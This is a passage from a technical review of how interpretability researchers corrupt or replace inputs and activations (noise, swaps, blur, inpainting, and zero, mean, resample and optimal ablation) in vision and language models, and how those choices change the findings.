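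But swaps sometimes give the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps concentrated the effect in fewer layers, with peaks up to four times as high. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", noise and swaps detected the same five heads by logit difference. They do not claim that results from noise are "illusory or overly inflated", but they recommend swaps where possible and accept noise where no comparable token exists or the tokens don't line up. Most photographs have no ready substitute either, which helps to explain why noise became common in image studies.

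### First uses on images

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues built what they describe as the first tool for causal tracing (also called activation patching) in a vision-language model. They studied BLIP, in which an image encoder feeds a question encoder, which feeds a decoder that writes the answer. They chose questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly.

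One experiment multiplied the embeddings by Gaussian noise instead of adding it. Each image's noise sample came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of ν, and was applied to all 577 patch embeddings. With ν = 0.1, nearly all the factors are between 0.8 and 1.2, so the embeddings change little. With ν = 5, about 42% of draws are negative and reverse the sign of the values they multiply. If every patch gets the same factors, patches with identical embeddings stay identical, so some of the image's layout may survive.

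To choose ν, Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 examples, with ten runs each. The average patching effect fell as the noise grew, and was negative at a few values. They chose 5, which they judged strong enough that patching was not trivial and weak enough that restoration was still possible. They therefore tuned the baseline on the quantity they wanted to measure. An independent criterion, such as BLIP's accuracy under noise, would have been safer.

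Restoring clean activations had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues say that BLIP may process vision and language separately until the end, or that its final layers may override what earlier layers contribute. The second explanation seems more likely, because every layer of BLIP's question encoder takes input from the image. After an early activation is restored, later layers still receive the noisy image and can corrupt the result again. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the noise scale is unclear, and suggest restoring several activations at once.

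Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, moved the noise to the pixels, but they don't give its scale. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was present in each of 500 photographs, then measured how much of the probability of "yes" lost to the noise came back when they restored each activation. Restoring attention in the middle layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect. But the object was always present, so a component that makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question would also score well.

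A second experiment, on images without noise, supports Li and colleagues' choice of layers. They took the outputs of the highest-scoring layers and added them again in later layers. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2% on a benchmark that includes questions about absent objects. Accuracy was only 78.5% when they restricted the procedure to the first ten layers, and 80.4% when they restricted it to the last ten.

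### Noise on every visual token: circuits for object hallucination

Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive of these noise studies, on object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image. They tested Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. They asked the models about absent objects that often occur with the objects in the photograph, such as a fork when there is a plate.

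Liu and colleagues added noise at 3σ to all visual tokens, then restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. They compared the effect of each restoration on questions the model normally answers correctly and on questions where it hallucinates. Components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers form what they call the visual grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinated answers form the hallucination pathway. Each model had between 26 and 48 such components. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination components were in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. Because this arrangement recurred across model families, they conclude that it probably develops in training and does not depend on a particular architecture.

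They also found that restoring a grounding component usually pushed the model towards the right answer on questions it normally got right, and towards the wrong answer on questions where it hallucinated. They infer that during hallucination these components have come to represent the model's non-visual guess. But the result follows partly from the method, because a patch restores values from the clean run, which in these cases ends in the hallucinated answer. A component that merely passes on the clean run's result would push in the same direction. The method doesn't guarantee the change of sign, since the hallucination components didn't show it consistently, but the change is only weak evidence about what the grounding components represent.

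In control experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for including a component, and both pathways remained in every model. They also decoded the intermediate layers directly into answers, without any noise, and the results supported the labels in four of the five models. With clean images as input, scaling down the outputs of hallucination components reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% on 400 held-out questions and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down random components in three of the models slightly increased hallucinations. Switching off the grounding components reduced all five models to chance.

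None of these controls tests a different corruption. Liu and colleagues report one kind of noise at one scale, and their threshold check reuses the same noisy runs. A different corruption could change which components belong to each pathway. Suppose that contributions add up, and that a component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, "no", in the clean run. If it adds 2 under noise, because noise biases the model towards "no", its effect is 1 − 2 = −1. If it adds nothing under a different corruption, its effect is +1.

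Chance accuracy doesn't rule out such a tendency. When Liu and colleagues switched off the grounding components, all five models scored about 50%, but four answered "no" to everything, while InternVL3-8B said "yes" to about half of the questions about absent objects.

The reduction in hallucinations is better supported, because Liu and colleagues measured it on clean images, but its meaning is less certain. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the rate of false reports fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 84.8% to 84.6%. If half of the held-out questions concerned objects that were present, as in the set used to choose the scaling factor, accuracy on those objects must have dropped from 88.0% to 73.6%. The same calculation gives a loss of 2 to 14 percentage points in the other four models. Scaling down the hallucination pathway seems to make the models answer "no" more often, whether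 or not the object is present, so some of the pathway's components may promote "yes" answers in general.

Patching a clean activation into a noisy run restores information from the clean image, but it also replaces an abnormal activation with a normal one, which could help by itself. A further control, patching in an activation from an unrelated clean image, would show how much of the effect comes from normality alone. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) included such random donors in a study of CLIP, a model that scores how well images and captions match. Activations from matched runs moved CLIP closer to the right caption than activations from random donors did. These experiments used no noise, so they don't show how much normality contributes in a noisy run.

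### When noise is good enough

Gaussian noise works on any image, takes little compute to generate, and requires no second photograph or generative model. The number and positions of the tokens stay the same, so activations from the original and corrupted runs line up. If the noise is strong enough, it removes most visual content at once. This makes it useful for finding where a model uses the image at all, because the corrupted image doesn't lead the model toward a particular answer.

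The best evidence in favor of noise comes from experiments on whole layers. Bhutani and colleagues compared noise, blur and low light in seven vision-language models with 28 to 48 layers. They restored the clean values of all the image tokens at one layer and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. In every model, this worked in early layers but not in later ones. The layer at which it stopped working differed between the three corruptions by at most 1.44 layers on one benchmark and 1.10 on another. Noise therefore need not distort the location of a broad transition if researchers match its strength to that of the alternatives. This evidence applies only to mild noise, because the test did not include damage as severe as Liu and colleagues used.

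Measurements of single tokens are less stable. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) asked whether the image tokens with the largest effects lie on the object that a question is about. They compared blur with the noise used to train diffusion models, which fades the image as it adds randomness. Under both, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object was close to zero in all six models. But the sizes of the effects depended on the corruption. The largest effect of a token averaged 0.54 under noise and 0.80 under blur in Qwen-2.5, but 0.95 and 0.64 in LLaVA-1.5. Results under noise were also much less repeatable. Across ten runs in LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation was 0.37 for noise and 0.003 for blur.

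Noise can also change the route that information takes through a model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that when models name an object, the last token normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens. Patching between two real images showed no role for the question tokens. With a corrupted image, however, the models could use a second route, in which the question tokens collect the visual information and pass it on. Patching in a noisy run can thus identify a route that the model can use but normally doesn't.

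## Blurring and inpainting

Blurring replaces a region with averages of its own pixels, and inpainting replaces it with content predicted from its surroundings. The results look more natural than constant colours or noise, which photographs rarely contain, but both methods can leave in place the information that the experimenter wanted to remove.

### What a blur removes

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region of an image whose deletion stops a classifier from recognising the object. They wanted deletion to imitate something that could happen to a real photograph. Since they could not retake each picture without the object, they considered a constant colour, noise and blur as substitutes. They used blur for most of their results.

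A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ pixels, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10. If a pattern repeats every λ pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

exp(−2π²σ² / λ²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 10 pixels keeps less than 1% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, 45% in one that repeats every 50, and 82% in one that repeats every 100. It doesn't change the average colour. Many ImageNet classifiers take images 224 pixels wide, so this blur erases fur, feathers and lettering but keeps a large object's colour, position and rough shape. If a network recognises goldfish as orange shapes on a dark background, blurring the fish will have little effect on its output, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the fish. Similarly, blurring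 the ball in a video game frame still shows roughly where the ball is.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, blurred the whole of 2,000 correctly classified photographs, again with σ = 10. The right class still received an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. They also replaced only the bird in 1,000 bird photographs, using four methods, and recorded how often a classifier still gave the right class.

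| Content of the bird's region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

The classifier recognised blurred birds three times as often as inpainted ones. Noise reduced accuracy the most, but accuracy alone can't show whether noise removed more information about the bird or did more damage. Some of the correct answers for inpainted images may come from the background, since a lake makes a duck more likely.

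Fong and Vedaldi normalised their scores so that the fully blurred image scored zero. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.32 for the blurred version, their scale covers only the 0.58 in between. It therefore leaves out any contribution from the colour and layout that remain after blurring.

They had a good reason to prefer blur, however. Their method learns a mask m, with one value per pixel from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep), by minimising

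λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

where λ is now a penalty weight that keeps the deleted area small, Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion, and f_c is the classifier's score for class c. The search can lower the score by deleting the object, but also by drawing a pattern that happens to confuse the network. In one case with a constant colour, the mask left a pole standing and added sharp marks to the sky. Constants and noise make such tricks easier because they create strong contrasts.

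Fong and Vedaldi also shifted the image randomly during the search, learned the mask at low resolution and penalised rough masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these additions as key to the method's visually compelling results. The tidy regions the method finds therefore partly reflect these constraints as well as the network. But the location of the regions did carry over to other baselines. When Fong and Vedaldi applied simplified versions of their masks to 5,000 images, the scores fell quickly whether the baseline was a constant, noise or blur.

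### Filling a region with plausible content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, objected that all three substitutes ignore the surrounding pixels and show the classifier unnatural images. They proposed to treat the hidden region as unknown and average the classifier's output over everything that it could plausibly contain:

p(c | x_rest) = E[p(c | x_rest, x_r)], with x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest)

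Here x_rest is the visible part of the image and x_r is the hidden region. Covert, Kim and Lee trained their vision transformers to output the same kind of average. Chang and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and approximated the average by using a generative model to fill in the missing content.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills: the mean colour, a blur, random colours, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two generative models. For each fill, they searched for the smallest region that had to stay visible for a ResNet to keep its answer. The share of this region that fell outside the annotators' box around the object was smallest with the stronger generative model. But when they drew their own box around the region and compared it with the annotators' box, that model did worse than the mean colour, failing on 57.0% of images compared with 53.1%. They reply that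 a classifier may need only a small part of the object, so its region should not fill the box. This is reasonable, but it also means that we can't use annotators' boxes to decide which fill is right.

Agarwal and Nguyen found that when this set-up searches for what must stay visible, the inpainter has to generate an entire background around an isolated object, which it was not trained to do. In bird photographs, the same generative model added feathers and beaks to the background. They therefore hid parts of the image instead, had the inpainter fill them from what remained, and built this approach into three existing attribution methods.

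One of these methods slides a grey square across the image and records how much the probability of the right class changes. When a square of 53 by 53 pixels lay outside the object's box, the probability still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square. With LIME, another of the methods, the classifier assigned about a fifth of the greyed-out images to three classes (jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom), but spread the inpainted versions almost evenly over the classes. All three methods also did better with inpainting on a test that greys out the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the fall in probability. The test used grey, so the improvement can't be explained by the inpainted versions using the same fill as the test.

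Stray feathers are a fault of the generative model, but even a good inpainter can fail to remove anything because it restores what the experimenter took out. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car with a grey square, the car's probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. The inpainter filled in the missing part of the car. A better inpainter will do this more reliably, because the region probably did contain more of the car.

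Chang and colleagues counted restoration as a success. They hid random pixels in 1,000 images and rated each fill by how much of the correct class's probability it recovered. They also expect their method to improve as generative models do. Better models will produce fewer artefacts, but even a perfect inpainter would restore every part of an object that can be inferred from the rest of the image, and the experimenter would measure almost no effect for those parts.

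### Two pixels that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example of this problem that can be worked by hand. An image has two pixels, which are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first pixel and ignores the second. In the image under study, both pixels are 1, so the output is 1.

Suppose the experimenter removes the first pixel. If the replacement depends on the neighbouring pixel, it must be 1 again, so the output stays at 1 and the effect is 0. If the replacement is independent of the neighbour, it is 0 half the time, so the average output falls to 0.5 and the effect is 0.5. Removing the second pixel has no effect in either case. So when replacements depend on the neighbour, removing either pixel alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the average output to 0.5.

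Shapley values, which come from game theory, can divide the credit between features that overlap in this way. They add the features one at a time and average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The calculation needs the average output for every set of visible pixels:

| Visible pixels | Filled from the neighbour | Filled independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
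| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With filling from the neighbour, whichever pixel comes earlier in the order raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each pixel gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. With independent filling, the first pixel adds 0.5 in both orders and the second adds nothing, so the values are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs of values add up to 0.5, the difference between this image's output and the average output.

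Janzing and colleagues think it is wrong to give an attribution of 0.25 to a pixel that the model never reads. A program's inputs cause its output, so an experimenter who sets one of them intervenes on the program, regardless of how the inputs are correlated in the outside world. Independent filling corresponds to that intervention. The objection to independent filling is that it also feeds the model a first pixel of 0 next to a second pixel of 1, a combination that never occurs in the data.

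A second model, which outputs the second pixel and ignores the first, agrees with the first model on every image that can exist. Filling from the neighbour gives the two models identical attributions, while independent filling gives them different ones, but only because it tests them on impossible images. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two kinds of filling agree only when the features are independent of each other, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

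Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked the features behind each prediction by Shapley value, and set them to their averages in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs attributions that are true to the model, because changing a feature the model doesn't use won't change its decision.

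The other case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling, which depends on the visible features, recovered more of the 40. The model had used some genes from correlated groups and ignored others, so attributions that were true to the data spread the credit back over the group. Switching to a model that spread its weights over correlated genes also helped, which suggests that the original model was part of the problem.

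*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two approaches by splitting the Shapley value into parts. In the two-pixel example, switching from independent to conditional filling moves 0.25 from the first pixel to the second, entirely because the pixels are correlated.

Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a particular network works, and Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is the best choice for most explanations. This advice is hard to follow with photographs. Independent filling means pasting in a piece of an unrelated picture, so the measured effect includes the network's response to the seams and the contradictory content. Inpainting avoids the seams, but it can't show whether the network recognises a freight car by its wheels or its body if each can be predicted from the other.

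### Masks that reveal the class

The choice of fill also affects tests that compare attribution methods by removing pixels in order of attribution. The removed region can itself reveal the class, as with the bird-shaped holes described earlier.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measured the size of this leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels the attributions ranked highest reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

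The paper separates this leak from the information in the pixels. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The experimenter wants only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third can cancel it, but only if the mask is hard to infer from the filled image. A constant fill makes the mask obvious, so the third term is close to zero and the whole leak counts. A good attribution method can then get a poor score, because the retrained network still recognises the class from the hole.

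The paper's ROAD test hides the mask by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. It solves for adjacent missing pixels together, then adds slight noise. This crude inpainting has no model of objects, so it can blend a hole into its surroundings but can't redraw a missing part such as a bird's beak.

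When removed pixels were filled with a constant, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a correlation of −0.01. Filling them by interpolation raised the correlation to 0.61. Interpolation also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. Skipping retraining reduced computing time by about 99%.

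These figures show that the rankings became more consistent, but not that they became correct. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the interpolation relies on neighbouring pixels in images resembling each other, and considers ROAD applicable only to vision.

### Forty ways to remove a region

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, made the broadest comparison of fills for images. They divided ImageNet photographs into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that they removed as a unit, and compared five fills:

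| Fill | Replacement | Depends on the rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The dataset's average colour | No |
| Training set | Content from a random training image | No |
| Histogram | One colour drawn from the image's own colours | Yes |
| cv2 | Values computed from the surrounding pixels | Yes |
| Diffusion | Content from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step | Yes |

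To compare the fills, they introduce the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. They replace superpixels in random order until none of the original image is left, record the probability of the originally predicted class at each step, and average these probabilities over steps and orders. A high score means the classifier can still use what remains of the image. The score has to track the original class because a fill that contains a duck can make the classifier confident about the duck, and scattered patches can make it confident about "checkerboard".

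Diffusion consistently had the highest scores. Content from training images did badly because it doesn't match the rest of the picture, even though each piece comes from a real photograph. The two-pixel example leaves out this drawback of independent filling. The choice of fill had a larger effect than any other factor tested, changing R-OMS by 0.188 (the interquartile range), compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the superpixels' shape.

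The best fill also depends on the size and number of patches and on how the model was trained. Simple fills did better with a few large patches, while cv2 and diffusion did better with many small ones, which are easier to predict. Constant patches had little effect on a ResNet-50 trained with extensive image alterations, but they disrupted the standard version of the same network.

A high R-OMS, which Blücher and colleagues read as a sign of reliability, can also mean that the fill removed very little. An inpainter that redrew every dog perfectly would get the highest possible score, and an experimenter who used it would find that no part of the dog mattered. A milder case appears in Blücher and colleagues' own results, where the score rose for all three simple fills when the superpixels followed the outlines of objects. They connect this rise to information leaking through the mask.

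They then tested how the fill changes the ranking of attribution methods. They combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and ran each on 100 images. In the first test, they removed superpixels from most to least influential, which should make the probability fall quickly. In the second, they reversed the order, which should keep the probability high. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods in the first test and 23 in the second.

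Some of these rankings disagree about which method is best. In one comparison of three methods, with the most influential superpixels removed first, integrated gradients came first when training-set content filled the gaps and last when diffusion filled them. Removing the least influential superpixels first reversed these two placings. A researcher who wanted to promote any of these methods could find a set-up that favoured it.

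Under the fills with the lowest R-OMS, random rankings did better than established attribution methods. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, had found the same with another classifier: masking random pixels lowered accuracy faster than masking pixels chosen by the attribution method Grad-CAM. Random pixels are scattered across the image, and Balasubramanian and Feizi showed with black squares that scattered masks do more damage than connected ones.

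The repair that Blücher and colleagues propose is to combine the two orders. Let LIF be the average probability when the least influential superpixels go first, and MIF the average when the most influential go first. The symmetric relevance gain is

SRG = LIF − MIF = (LIF − R-OMS) + (R-OMS − MIF)

The two brackets are the improvements over a random order. If R-OMS is 0.3, a method with LIF = 0.6 and MIF = 0.1 gains 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. One-sided tests are unstable because the maximum gain in each order depends on the fill. When a fill is so disruptive that R-OMS is only 0.05, no method can gain more than 0.05 by removing the most influential superpixels first, so the ranking depends on small accidents. Removing the least influential first can then gain up to 0.95. The sum has a maximum of 1 whatever the fill.

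With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided gains. R-OMS cancels out of the formula, but LIF and MIF both still depend on the fill, so the stability observed in experiments with these classifiers might not hold for others.

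*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) also scores an explanation against its own reversed ranking, and extends the idea to other measures of quality. On a small dataset with ten features, it was possible to check all 3.6 million rankings. Comparing each ranking with its reverse preserved the original order of quality for 85% of pairs of rankings. Comparing with random rankings instead took more than six of them to match that result.

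SRG helps researchers choose an attribution method, but not which fill to use when they explain a single image. That choice still changes the result. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with different fills and tested them with cv2. Shapley values that also used cv2 scored 0.47, and those that used the mean colour scored 0.40. Matching the test's fill gave an advantage, but Shapley values scored higher than layer-wise relevance propagation (0.35) even without it.

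### Diffusion models as a source of baselines

Newer image generators can follow a written prompt, so an experimenter can choose what fills the removed region. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses this to test attribution methods. It removes the patches that a method ranks highest and has Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, fill them in to try to produce the class that the classifier ranked second. That class is then the baseline, and the result shows which patches distinguish it from the top-ranked class.

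The test uses only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. It replaces patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the model handles isolated pixels poorly. It also replaces at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the model often produces the second class by adding another object, and the classifier's output then changes even if the attribution method chose the wrong patches.

In medicine, as *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recounts, researchers have used inpainting to remove tumours and to replace lesions with healthy tissue. Healthy tissue is a deliberate choice of baseline. An inpainter that had learned from scans of all patients might draw the tumour back, especially if swelling around the hole gave it away. One that had learned only from healthy people would measure the effect of a tumour relative to health, which is probably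 what a doctor wants to know. The generator's training data are therefore part of the baseline, even when the filled image looks entirely real. (Diffusion models can also change one attribute of an object and keep the object in place, which gives a matched pair instead of a removal.)

An edited image can also provide the corrupted run in activation patching. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) runs an image classifier on a version of the image without a chosen visual cue, and uses that run to build interventions at each layer. It goes beyond attribution maps because a map may keep highlighting a cue after the cue's location is no longer enough to control the prediction.

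There is some evidence that inpainting suits this use. In a vision transformer, Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion fills and dropped tokens gave similar R-OMS scores and similar hidden activations. Like noise, inpainting keeps the full set of tokens. But patching depends on a difference between the runs, and where the inpainter has restored the cue, the runs differ little or not at all.

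## Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacements inside the network

An activation baseline doesn't require a realistic background, but the overwritten activation still needs a value. This can be zero, the mean activation, the activation on another input, or a constant found by optimisation.

### The four replacements and their expected loss

Let h(x) be a component's activation on input x, f(x) the network's output, and f(x; a) the output when the experimenter sets that activation to a. A loss L measures how far the altered output is from the original one. For language models it is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The expected loss of a constant a over random inputs X is

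D(a) = E[L(f(X; a), f(X))]

| Ablation | Value that replaces h(x) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | D(0) |
| Mean | μ = E[h(X′)], the average over a reference set | D(μ) |
| Resample | h(X′), where X′ is another input drawn independently of X | E[D(h(X′))] |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that minimises D(a) | D(a*) |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduced the last of these and proves that its expected loss is never higher than that of the other three. Zero and the mean are both constants, and a* is the constant with the lowest D, so neither can have a lower expected loss. With resampling, X′ is independent of X, so the expected loss given a drawn value a is D(a). The overall expected loss of resampling is the average of D(a) over all draws, which can't be below D(a*) because no individual D(a) is.

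The proof fails if the replacement depends on the input, because the best replacement would then be h(x) itself, with a loss of zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover noise added to h(x), or activations from an input chosen to match x. It also holds only on average, so another value may do less damage than a* on a particular image. No formula gives a*, so the paper approximates it by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

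### An activation that is never zero

Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer outputs its absolute value, which is always 1. The mean activation is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation both insert a value that never occurs and change the output to 0. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, and the optimal constant is also +1 or −1, so both methods leave the output at 1.

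The right answer depends on the question. The sign of the activation doesn't change the output, so an effect of 0 correctly shows that the component passes on nothing useful about the input. But the next layer still depends on receiving a value of size 1, which is what an effect of 1 reflects.

The ranking changes if the next layer passes the activation on unaltered. With squared error as the loss, the results are:

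| Replacement | Next layer outputs the absolute value | Next layer outputs the activation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, resampling inserts the right sign half the time and is off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Here the mean is the optimal constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* states more generally that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared distance and the rest of the network is linear in the activation, with coefficients that don't depend on that activation. Real networks are mostly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

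The paper attributes the damage from any replacement to two causes. "Deletion" is the loss of the information in h(x). "Spoofing" is the effect of what the new value adds, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. For example, a classifier might receive one of two equally likely inputs, each from a different class, and always assign probability 1 to the correct class. If it lost the information about which input it received and assigned each class a probability of 0.5, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If it received the activation from the other input, it would assign probability 1 to the wrong class, and its loss would be infinite. Resampling inserts the other input's activation on half the draws, even though it inserts only values that the component really produces.

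### Measurements in GPT-2

The experiments in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* all concern language. One experiment ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in turn, on the John and Mary sentences. For comparison, it also replaced activations with those from the same sentence with its names changed, the kind of replacement Zhang and Nanda recommend.

| Replacement | Average loss per component | Rank correlation with the name swap |
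|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Name swap | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. All four methods remove everything the activation reveals about the input, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* attributes all the extra loss under the other three to spoofing. On this reading, most of the loss measured with the older methods was an effect of the inserted value. For the name swap, the median ratio was much higher, at 88.9%, so the large gap between the two averages must come from a minority of components.

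Most researchers care more about the order of the components than the size of the loss, and the choice between the mean and resampling made almost no difference to that order. Replacing with zero changed it more, with a correlation of only 0.590.

A second experiment searched for circuits and ablated everything outside them. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections intact, the best circuit's loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under the name swap, 62% lower than under the mean and 88% lower than under resampling. Small circuits thus reproduce the model's behaviour much better when the rest of the network receives constants trained for this purpose. But such constants could also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The paper acknowledges this risk but considers it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping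 many spare mechanisms.

The third experiment revisited factual recall in GPT-2 XL, hiding the subject of each sentence with a trained constant instead of Gaussian noise and then restoring attention layers five at a time at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest figure under noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, where little seems to happen, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The paper interprets this sharper contrast as more precise localisation. That is plausible, but sharpness alone is weak evidence, since noise itself gave sharper peaks than word swaps in Zhang and Nanda's study of the same model.

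### What mean ablation preserves

An activation can be split into the reference mean and a deviation from it:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to distinguish the two simplest methods. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The study still uses zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal.

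Whether to keep μ depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses a direct connection from the input only for each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. An earlier study had graded three automatic search methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the methods to score individual connections and graded them against the circuit defined by resampling, all three were perfect.

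With photographs, the choice of reference set determines which features an ablation leaves unchanged. Suppose a component's activation is 1 when the image contains an animal and 0 otherwise, and the test image shows a dog. If the reference set contains only dogs, the mean is 1, and mean ablation has no effect. If four in ten reference photographs contain animals, the mean is 0.4, and mean ablation lowers the activation by 0.6. The dog-only set suits a study of how the network tells breeds apart, and the mixed set suits a study of how it recognises animals. The same is true for resampling, except that each draw from the mixed set replaces the activation with either 0 or 1 instead of 0.4.

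Mean replacement preserves a constant activation, but it may not preserve a property that stays constant while the activation varies. In the plus-or-minus-one example, the activation always has magnitude 1, which resampling preserves but averaging does not.

A second choice is whether to average each position separately. Suppose a component in a vision transformer is 1 on patches of sky and 0 elsewhere. If the top half of the image is sky in 60% of the reference photographs and the bottom half never is, the separate means are 0.6 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the ablated network still receives the usual layout of a landscape. A single mean of 0.3 removes this layout, but may also remove position information that later layers need for any image. Pooling the positions is therefore better for testing whether the network uses the layout, and separate means are better if the experimenter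 wants to treat the usual layout as given.

In text, few sentences reach the later positions, and the mean activation at the last position of the longest sentence is just that sentence's own activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* avoids this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Images of a fixed size fill every position, but models that accept images of any shape could have the same problem.

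Replacing each position in a feature map (the grid of values that one convolutional filter produces) with its own mean can do more damage than replacing the whole map with zeros. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that the damage was significantly greater in networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that many convolutional networks set negative values to zero, so a unit may be inactive on most images. If a unit is 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes, while zero is its usual value.

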